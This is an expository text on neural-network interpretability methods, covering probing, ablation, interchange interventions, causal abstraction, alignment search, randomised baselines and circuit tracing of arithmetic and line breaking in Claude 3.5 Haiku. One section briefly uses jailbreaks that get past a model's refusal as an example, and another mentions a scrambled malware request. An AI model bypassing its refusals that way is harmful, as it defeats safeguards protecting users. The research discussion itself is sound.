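If a selective probe scores well, and much better than on an untrained network, we can reasonably conclude that training has made the property easy to read at that position and layer. The score justifies testing whether the network uses the property, but it doesn't predict the result and may not even show where to intervene. For *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) further trained the language model Pythia-160M to report bracket depth. The probe did best at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

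Failing to decode something is weak evidence that it is absent. When Han and colleagues tried to repeat their comparison with a different kind of probe, only 2 of 12 probes for the next candidate in one model improved on their training data. They treated this as a failure of the probes, since it was not evidence of what the activations contained.

An ablation that has no effect is also weak evidence, because it may not have removed the information. Suppose the small network's hidden layer held shape twice, *h* = (shape, shape), and its output was *y* = 3 times the second number. If a probe used only the first number, erasing that direction would leave (0, shape), and *y* wouldn't change even though it depends entirely on shape. If the output used the first number instead, the same erasure would reduce *y* to 0, but shape could still be decoded perfectly from the second. Neither result would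 show how the network behaves without information about shape, because the hidden layer still holds it in both cases.

Jiang removed a probe's direction from the activations of trained networks, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. In nearly every case, the new probe was about as accurate as the old one. The networks had four layers and used several designs, including transformers. In two of the tasks, they had to track whether the number of ones so far was odd, or the combined effect of a series of reorderings. Removing a single direction lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent, which could easily have led a researcher to conclude that they didn't use the information.

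Jiang then removed directions one after another, as in amnesic probing, until no linear probe beat chance or he had removed 100 of the 128. In nine of ten combinations of task and network design, the networks lost between 78 and 98 per cent of their accuracy above chance. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4 per cent. In a third task, where the networks had to report bracket depth, removing 32 directions reduced a transformer's accuracy above chance by 83 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random directions. This result is compatible with that of Sharma and colleagues, whose networks had to predict brackets but not report depth.

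Their study contains a similar warning, though. Erasing the decoded identity of the most recent open bracket from the residual stream did far less damage than cutting the attention link. A network needs that information to choose the right closing bracket, so the erasure probably left much of it in place. The researchers also repeated their experiments with sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. In three of four networks, cutting the second layer's link from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also carried the information through its first layer, so they had to cut the link in both layers. In other networks, later layers may compensate for the damage.

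Retraining a linear probe after an ablation takes little compute and tests whether the probe can still read the information, but it can't detect information in other forms. Only one of Jiang's four-layer networks lost the linearly readable information and still performed as well as before. That network tracked whether the number of ones was odd, and after Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4 per cent, barely above chance. The network must have been using the information in a form that linear probes couldn't read, or getting it from somewhere else.

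## What interventions can and cannot show

An ablation usually tests the loose prediction that a network will do worse without some piece of information. Researchers can test a more precise prediction if they write down the algorithm they think the network follows and work out how a particular change inside that algorithm would affect the answer.

### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a researcher suspects that it does so in two steps:

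*S* = *a* + *b*

output = *S* + *c*

The researcher also suspects that a certain group of units in the second layer holds *S*. An interchange intervention tests both guesses at once:

1. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the activations of those units. If the hypothesis is right, they hold 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, for which the normal answer is 6, but overwrite those units with the saved activations.
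3. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives when *S* is 9, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

This is activation patching with the expected answer worked out in advance. An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis, but a single swap can mislead. The table shows what would happen if the units held some other quantity and that quantity affected the output only through those units. In the second column, the saved activations come from the input 4, 5, 9.

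| What the units hold | Output, source 4, 5, 6 | Output, source 4, 5, 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing the output uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 18 |

A network that starts by adding *b* and *c* also answers 12 with the first source, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

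Even perfect accuracy does not show that the network has already added *a* and *b* at these units. If the units hold *a* and *b* separately and a later layer adds them, every swap still produces the predicted answer. The test shows that the rest of the network depends on these units for *a* + *b*, whether they hold the sum or the two separate values. In the base-digit networks, too, the inputs combined later than the probes had suggested.

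### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind this test. It compares a low-level system *L*, such as a network, with a high-level algorithm *H*, using two translations. One, *τ*, turns states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, *ω*, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. *H* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that *ω* covers,

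*τ*(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after *ω*(*i*))

We must therefore get the same values whether we change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change and run the algorithm with it. In the addition example, overwriting the units translates to setting *S* to 9, and both procedures give 12.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction adds that information by assigning each variable of the algorithm its own group of units, with no overlap between groups, and leaving the remaining units unassigned.

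Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small network built by hand as an example. It receives two pairs of items, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to decide whether the pairs are alike in being matched or unmatched. Two matching pairs should get a "yes", and so should two mismatched pairs. The obvious algorithm has three steps:

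*B*₁ = whether the first two items are the same

*B*₂ = whether the last two items are the same

answer = whether *B*₁ and *B*₂ agree

In the network, two hidden units compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are 0 if the first two inputs are equal, and otherwise one is positive. The pair therefore encodes *B*₁, although neither unit does so alone. Two other units encode *B*₂ in the same way.

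Training rarely produces such neat groups of units. In earlier work, Geiger and others looked for them in a network trained on this task and found none that fit the algorithm. After they rotated the hidden layer's coordinates, the algorithm did fit.

### An account of computing over representations

Philosophers have long asked when a physical system carries out a particular computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between the system's states and a program's states were enough, far too many systems would trivially qualify. A common response is to require the system's parts to affect one another as the program's variables do. Geiger and colleagues formalize this requirement by saying that a network implements an algorithm if, after a suitable change of coordinates, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

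The definition also covers representation, because a variable's place in the algorithm largely determines what it stands for. On this account, the network's units stand for whatever the variable they implement stands for. In the case of two faces, *B*₂ meets Harding's three criteria. Its value tracks whether the faces have the same expression, and the network needs that value to get the answer right. The value can also be wrong. If both faces are smiling and a researcher sets *B*₂ to "different", the network responds as though they didn't match.

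Geiger and colleagues conclude that talk of misrepresentation may depend on preferring a simpler description of a network to a more accurate one. Suppose a trained network follows the algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as matching. Under the original algorithm, the network seems to misrepresent that pair. However, a second algorithm that includes the exception fits the network perfectly, and under that description the network makes no error.

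### Learning which directions to swap

Single units are often the wrong thing to swap. Suppose the small network stored the sum and difference of its two hidden numbers:

*h* = (shape + colour, shape − colour)

A red square then gives (2, 0) and a red circle gives (0, −2). Copying the first unit's value from the circle's run into the square's gives (0, 0), which none of the four possible inputs produces. Copying the component along the direction (1, 1), which encodes shape, gives (0, −2), the activation for a red circle.

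Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a layer, decides how many dimensions each variable of the algorithm will get, and starts with an arbitrary rotation *W* of the activations. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take the activations *h*₁ and *h*₂ from runs on two different inputs, and rotate both.
2. Replace the dimensions assigned to a variable in the first with those from the second.
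3. Rotate back and let the network finish its run.
4. Adjust *W* so that the output moves closer to the algorithm's prediction, without changing the network's own weights.

If *D* is the matrix that keeps the chosen dimensions and sets the others to zero, the new activation is

*ĥ* = *W*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Wh*₁ + *DWh*₂]

The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs that the search didn't use. Lampinen and colleagues warned that interventions may only confirm the easy features researchers had already found. The search starts from a hypothesis, so it doesn't depend on which directions have the most variance, but it can still only find variables that the hypothesis includes.

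### Aligning any algorithm with any network

A rotation is a linear map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test becomes empty. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

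- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

An unrestricted map can work roughly like a lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, they also determine the value of any variable defined on it. After a swap, the map can return whichever activation makes the network give the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable in practice, and show that transformers with random starting weights almost always meet the second one if rounding is ignored.

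The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test whether one could be found, they repeated the search on the paired-items task, using a flexible reversible network in place of the rotation. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer of the trained network, which would suggest that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex map still reached more than 80 per cent accuracy in a network with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

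They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and have to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to pick the recipient. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy from the start of training to the end.

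This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can already do the task. The map must have performed much of the computation itself. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) therefore treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network implements it.

### How much freedom to give the map

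The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps tracked the model's own performance much more closely over training and came close to perfect only at the end. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences encode a symbol's position in the size of a vector. Several positions therefore share one direction, and a linear map can't separate them.

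Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss variables that the network uses, and a sufficiently flexible map will find variables that the network doesn't use. They lean towards linear maps in the Pythia case but say they can't formally justify the preference. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

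Researchers can also vary the map's complexity and report how accuracy changes. In both of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, simpler maps became more successful as training progressed, which seems to reflect something about the network. But there is no rule for how much complexity a given gain in accuracy should justify. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it, though Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as one answer.

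Geiger and colleagues accept that, if any map is allowed, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers, because each alignment gives a way to control the network. But they deny that every such alignment is an explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with untested inputs. For example, a child who solves the paired-items task with shapes and faces by comparing two comparisons should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows. For language models, they cite Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict performance on altered versions of a task, such as asking whether a price falls within a range after changing the currency.

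Researchers can test this reply. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. The same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split into training and test data wouldn't have exposed the problem.

### Testing the parts that an explanation leaves out

Interchange intervention accuracy usually checks only the final output and doesn't intervene on units that the hypothesis leaves out. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, examined how much this matters. They simulated systems for which they knew a correct high-level explanation, including a gas, logic circuits and a microprocessor. They also wrote incorrect explanations and compared how well more than 30 measures distinguished these from the correct ones.

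In six further tests, the researchers planted a fault that was invisible in normal operation or appeared only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the six. A new measure, which also checks intermediate variables and changes several at once, detected four. It detected all six when they also injected noise into the units that the explanation had left out. If those units are irrelevant, as the explanation implies, the noise should have no effect.

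The number of interventions needed to detect a false explanation depends mostly on how often the explanation fails. In one test, the network ranked the numbers in a list, and the false explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest. For a list of 10 numbers, this happens one time in 10, and about 25 interventions were enough to detect the failure 95 per cent of the time. The size of the network made little difference.

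The new measure evaluates a map that someone has already chosen, so it doesn't rule out the contrived maps behind Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Injecting noise also made the correct explanation look worse in one of the six tests, because it sometimes pushed the system into states it would never normally reach.

### Self-repair and masking

Self-repair is one of several problems that affect interventions whether or not researchers have a full algorithm in mind. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed components that earlier tests had identified as important to a language model's behaviour, and the behaviour didn't change. They called this the hydra effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to redundant pathways.

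Removing a component can leave the output unchanged even if the component normally contributes to it. Suppose component *A* adds 3 to a logit, and a later component *B* adds whatever is needed to bring the total up to 3. Normally *B* adds 0. If *A* is removed, *B* adds 3 and the logit stays the same. Removing only *B* also changes nothing. A researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both lowers the logit to 0. Removing *A* while holding *B* at its normal value of 0 would also lower the logit to 0, which shows that *A* contributes 3 in an undisturbed run.

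One cause can also mask another without any repair. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two units, *A* and *B*, each copy an input *X* that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. When *X* is 1, setting *A* to 0 doesn't change the output because *B* is still 1. Setting *A* to 1 when *X* is 0 does change it. The results are reversed for a network whose output is 1 only if both units are 1.

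| Output is 1 if | Set *A* to 0 when *X* = 1 | Set *A* to 1 when *X* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *A* or *B* is 1 | Output stays 1 | Output becomes 1 |
| *A* and *B* are both 1 | Output becomes 0 | Output stays 0 |

Each intervention on its own would miss *A* in one of these networks. Interchange interventions cover both columns if the researcher swaps in both directions.

In the first network, a researcher looking for a circuit would also find three equally good candidates, because keeping only *A*, only *B* or both reproduces the network's normal output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between *A* and *B*. The researcher could sensibly report that either pathway is enough. Adding the interventions on single units distinguishes the three candidates, because only the circuit with both units predicts all the results. This case is easy because the two pathways are known.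 In a large network, where a backup may operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

### States the network never normally enters

An intervention can create activations that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping individual coordinates between natural activations will eventually do this, unless the set of natural activations is shaped like a box aligned with the coordinate axes. For example, if natural activations always lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

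They then tested three common methods: adding a difference between average activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

An unnatural activation is sometimes harmless. If the small network computes only *y* = 3·shape, even an impossible colour value can't affect *y*. In general, adding a vector *v* to an activation *h* doesn't affect the next step if that step's weights *W* satisfy *Wv* = 0, since then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. But an unnatural activation is a problem when it triggers a pathway that is normally inactive. That pathway may produce the answer the hypothesis predicts, or it may change behaviour on inputs the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. A change that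 doesn't affect the final output may still invalidate a conclusion about an intermediate step.

One partial remedy is to penalize the alignment search for producing activations unlike natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this penalty made the altered activations more natural without reducing accuracy. A version applied only to the directions under test also made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks.

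### Waking a dormant pathway

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that swapping a direction can produce a false positive when the direction combines two parts. One part varies with the feature of interest but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it has the same value for every input.

The arithmetic is short. Let a layer hold two numbers, (*p*, *q*). The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and nothing uses it. The second is always 0. The network gets the colour by a separate route that bypasses this layer, and its output is

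*z* = 2·colour + 4*q*

so *z* is 2 for red and −2 for blue. Now take the direction (1, 1) and swap the part of the activation along it from a blue run into a red one. The layer changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and *z* becomes 2 − 4 = −2, exactly the output for blue. The swap makes it look as if the layer supplies the colour. In normal operation it never does.

Distributed alignment search optimizes for any direction that produces the predicted output, so it could easily select this one. Swapping the two numbers separately would expose the problem, because neither swap would have any effect. The output doesn't depend on *p*, and *q* is 0 in both runs. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues have published a reply to Makelov's argument, and researchers still disagree about how much such cases undermine the method.

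### Results from random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard statistics identified regions of its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability methods produce similar results on untrained networks with random weights. Its evidence on causal methods comes partly from Sutter and colleagues and partly from Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025). In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the latter group searched small networks exhaustively and found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks.

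The proposed safeguard is to apply the whole method to a number of randomised networks as well, and count how often they score at least as well as the real one:

*p* = (1 + number of randomised networks that match or beat the real one) / (1 + number of randomised networks)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In an interchange study, the test requires learning a new alignment map for each random network. The flexible maps in the Pythia experiments would fail the test, because they reached 100 per cent on untrained models too.

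The paper's experiments apply the test to probes on BERT. At every layer, probes predicted whether a film review was positive far better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. As in the base-digit networks, much of the information is decodable before training, so when a probe fails the test, its score isn't evidence of learning, but the information may still be present. The right comparison depends on the claim, and researchers can also randomise only some layers, rotate the activations or shuffle the labels.

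### Double dissociation

An ablation that disrupts only one task may have damaged the network generally, with that task being more easily disrupted than others. In a double dissociation, removing one part impairs task A but spares task B, and removing another part impairs B but spares A. General damage can't easily produce both results. Erasing colour and erasing shape produced this pattern in the small network's two outputs.

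In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) applied the design to recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps. They trained the networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and compared two tasks that seem unrelated. In one, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it has to report which of two stimuli is stronger.

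The researchers learned a transformation that divided the hidden layer into three blocks, one for each of the two tasks and one for everything else. They trained it so that each task's block alone contained enough information to do that task. Then they set one task's block to zero at every time step, converted the result back to normal activations, and tested both tasks. Their score is higher when this harms the block's own task without harming the other.

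| How they divided the hidden layer | Network with softplus units | Network with tanh units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Into groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh are two nonlinear functions that networks can apply between layers. The ablations show that the two tasks are partly separable in tanh networks, along directions that combine multiple units. Earlier researchers had concluded that these networks have no modular structure, because most of their units respond during both tasks.

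Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for grammar and meaning in language models. The evidence for these is weaker because they tested the subspaces by checking which inputs were close together in each one. This shows that the information is separable, but not that the models use it separately. Even a clean double dissociation doesn't show what the network does with either part of the activations.

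### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many disputed findings in interpretability arise because researchers report evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another. They sort claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests, except when a user bypasses its training with a "jailbreak".

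| Question | What an answer supports | What it doesn't support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal is decodable at this layer | The model computes refusal here |
| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
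| For one prompt that got past the model, which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked in this run | The same change would work for other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can change a prompt, rerun it and see what happens, but that doesn't show what an untried change would have done.

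Even the right kind of experiment may not settle the question, because several explanations can predict the same results. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations the evidence leaves open. For example, someone who finds a circuit by ablation has measured what that ablation does on the prompts tested, but a different circuit might have passed the same test, as in the network with two redundant units.

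## Tracing one computation from input to output

The interventions described so far all start from a guess about which units or directions to change. Circuit tracing derives that guess from the network. It produces a graph of the steps that led to one output on one prompt, and researchers then test parts of the graph by intervening on the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the version used at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models.

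### Replacing the MLPs

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs from transcoder features because single neurons are often hard to interpret. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, using only a few active features at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one.

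Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model. In tests on an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular output, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back as fixed terms and freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt.

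With attention frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ · *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w* is the total weight of the direct paths between them. A source with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the target's input. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows running from the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the logits.

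Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning step keeps the parts that most influence the output, directly or through intermediate features. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains parallel paths. One combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5". Others estimate the sum's rough size, at around 92. Combined, these paths favour 95. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues set the "ends in 6" features to the negative of their normal values in the original model. The features for a sum ending in 5 weakened, the rough estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but the researchers warn against reading much into it.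 Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 would predict a last digit of 2.

In a broader check, the researchers ablated features and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72. When they made matching changes to the local replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

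### What the graphs leave out

When attention is frozen, a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but that explains little because it omits how the model finds the token that followed "Aunt" last time, as in the two-head circuit that Elhage and colleagues described.

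Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Before the scores become attention weights, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the two residual streams with a weight matrix between them. If each stream is approximately a sum of features, multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

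score ≈ Σ *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ

Here *u*ᵢ is a feature's contribution at the attending position, and *v*ⱼ is a feature's contribution at the position it might attend to. The largest terms show which pairs of features contribute most to the score. In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads responded partly to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed those features from the heads' attention calculation, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

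Getting this result required changing between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads. Freezing the attention of all the other heads cut the number needed by more than half, which suggests that later heads were compensating. The method also explains each attention score separately, although positions compete for a head's attention, so a researcher may still have to work out by hand why the head did not attend somewhere else.

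The other large gap is the transcoder's error. With 30 million features, the best transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. Errors appear in a graph as nodes with no incoming arrows, so a path that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace the model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers couldn't find where the refusal came from.

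### A line that nearly fills

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width. Emails, source code and court rulings are often formatted this way. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict a newline token whenever the next word won't fit on the current line. The input doesn't specify how long each token is, and the model has to infer the maximum width from earlier lines.

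In the main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". A second version changes the atomic number to 50, so the missing word is "tin".

| | Number 13 | Number 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Characters used | 42 | 42 |
| Characters left | 8 | 8 |
| Next word, with its space | 9 (" aluminum") | 4 (" tin") |
| Length if the word stays on the line | 51 | 46 |
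| Correct prediction | newline | " tin" |

The researchers began with an attribution graph for the aluminum prompt. They built it from a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. The graph contained features for the length of the current line and for the width of the previous one. Both fed into features for being close to the limit. These combined with features for the word "aluminum" to activate a feature that raised the newline's logit.

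### Adding up token lengths

A token's embedding contains information about how many characters the token has. Attention heads in the model's first two layers (0 and 1) turn these lengths into a running count of the characters in the line.

At the start of a line, one such head in layer 0 attends only to the previous newline. After about four tokens, its attention spreads to recent words. While it attends to the newline, the line must still be short, and the head's output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. Once it no longer attends to the newline, about eight tokens have passed, and its output favours a count of about 40 characters, or roughly five per token. The head then shifts this estimate down if the tokens were short and up if they were long.

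Other heads do the same with different starting points. The combined output of five heads in layer 0 predicts the true count with an *R*² of 0.93, and 11 heads across both layers reach 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten crosscoder features that represent the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen as the count rises. To see the representation as a whole, they averaged the residual stream at layer 2 separately for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95 per cent of their variance. They call this kind of curve a manifold, meaning a shape on which position varies smoothly. Here, position varies with the count.

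A linear probe trained on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an *R*² of 0.985. On its own, this result would have suggested a simpler representation. The probe uses only the curve's position along one direction, so its score does not measure how the curve bends in the others.

### Rotating one curve against another

The bends matter because attention heads can compare values only by multiplying vectors together. Newline tokens use a similar curve to represent the width of the line they end, and a head at the current position can compare its own count with that width.

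Suppose the count and the width are each a unit vector on a circle, at an angle of 2 degrees per character. Their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. If the head first rotates the count forward by 16 degrees, or 8 characters, the dot product is highest when exactly 8 characters are left. If the count and the width were each a single number instead, their product would rise with both, whether or not the line was nearly full.

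| Count | Width | Characters left | Product of single numbers | Cosine after rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 2,100 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.72 |
| 42 | 100 | 58 | 4,200 | −0.17 |
| 92 | 100 | 8 | 9,200 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows have the same space left and the same cosine, so one rotation works for every width. A plain circle gives a broad peak, with a cosine of 0.72 even when 30 characters are left. The model's curve has more dimensions and bends more sharply, so it separates nearby counts better.

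The researchers found heads that do this, which they call boundary heads. They trained a probe for each possible count and each possible width, then compared the directions of the count probes with those of the width probes. In the residual stream, the directions are most similar when the count and width are equal, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25 at most. After a boundary head's weights transform the directions, the maximum similarity is close to 1 and occurs where the count is slightly below the width. The weights of a random head in the same layer produce almost no such pattern.

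One boundary head isn't enough to distinguish every count of characters left, since the first that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. Two others in the same layer use different rotations and are most sensitive over other ranges. The sum of the three outputs forms a curve that spaces the values evenly, and two dimensions account for 92 per cent of its variance. After finding one such head, the researchers correctly predicted that there must be more.

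### Deciding whether the word fits

The boundary features, about a third of the way through the model, respond to the space left regardless of which word comes next. At about 90 per cent of its depth, the model represents the space left and the length of the next token along perpendicular directions.

Representing the two quantities along separate directions makes the decision easy to read out. If the amount left and the amount needed are coordinates, the aluminum prompt is at (8, 9) and the tin prompt is at (8, 4). The line where the coordinates are equal separates words that fit from words that don't. If the model instead added both quantities along one shared direction, 8 left with 9 needed and 12 left with 5 needed would both give 17, although only the second word fits.

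Gurnee and colleagues derived a flat boundary from the average activations in three dimensions, then applied it to individual positions in real text. It separated positions where a newline belongs from other positions with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen newline position scored higher than a randomly chosen other position 91 per cent of the time. Some errors occur because the model's prediction of the next word can be wrong.

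### Testing the account

To test whether the model uses the count, the researchers zeroed the directions that carry it at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. As a baseline, they zeroed the same number of random directions.

They then changed the count instead of removing it. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. They did this only within the six dimensions of the curve, at three early layers and the last two tokens, and it was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar swap in the two dimensions that represent the remaining space also changed the newline prediction. The model behaved as though the line had a different length, which is the kind of induced error Harding's third criterion requires.

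These swaps add a difference between averages, and Grant and colleagues showed that such edits can create activations no input would produce. Gurnee and colleagues devised a test that avoids this problem because it changes only the text. They based it on what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to the characters "@@", which mark off sections in git diffs. These files list the changes between two versions of a program, and it may make sense to start counting after the "@@" there.

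If those heads supply the count, "@@" in ordinary prose should disturb the count even when the line's length stays the same. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt disrupted the newline prediction, and the heads attended to the "@@" as well as to the previous newline. The researchers call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings that make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

To test whether any odd pair of characters would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 pairs in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79, and a newline remained the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, and most of these looked like code or separators. Pairs that drew more of the counting heads' attention tended to lower it more. This is a correlation, so some pairs may have acted through another mechanism, but the researchers had chosen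 "@@" based on the heads' behaviour before they tried it.

The illusion also appeared when they asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one piece could make the model wrongly choose it as the shorter one. When the text after the "@@" was still longer than the other piece, the model chose the other piece. This is what one would expect if the model was counting from the "@@".

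### What the curve alone would have missed

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They hadn't thought to separate the character count from the line width, didn't expect the width to be present only at newline tokens, and were training probes for a single straight direction. The attribution graph then showed them which quantities to look for and where.

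Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines when the researchers read the texts that activated them. Their roles became clear only when the researchers measured how strongly they activated on prose wrapped at known widths.

Even knowing the exact shape of the curve would not have shown what the model computes with it. The curve ripples, so that counts some distance apart have negative similarity and counts further apart have positive similarity again. The researchers reproduced these ripples in a simulation without text. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its neighbours in the sequence and repelled the rest. Other work has found similar curves for colours, years and dates. The ripples come from packing many ordered values into a few dimensions, so they don't reveal how a model uses those values.

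In the residual stream, the curves for count and width are only weakly aligned, and the comparison between them appears only in the weights of particular attention heads. Tracing the count forward to those weights showed that the model computes the space left on the line, how it does so, and why it needs several heads. It also suggested the illusion, which could not have been predicted from a description of the curve's shape.

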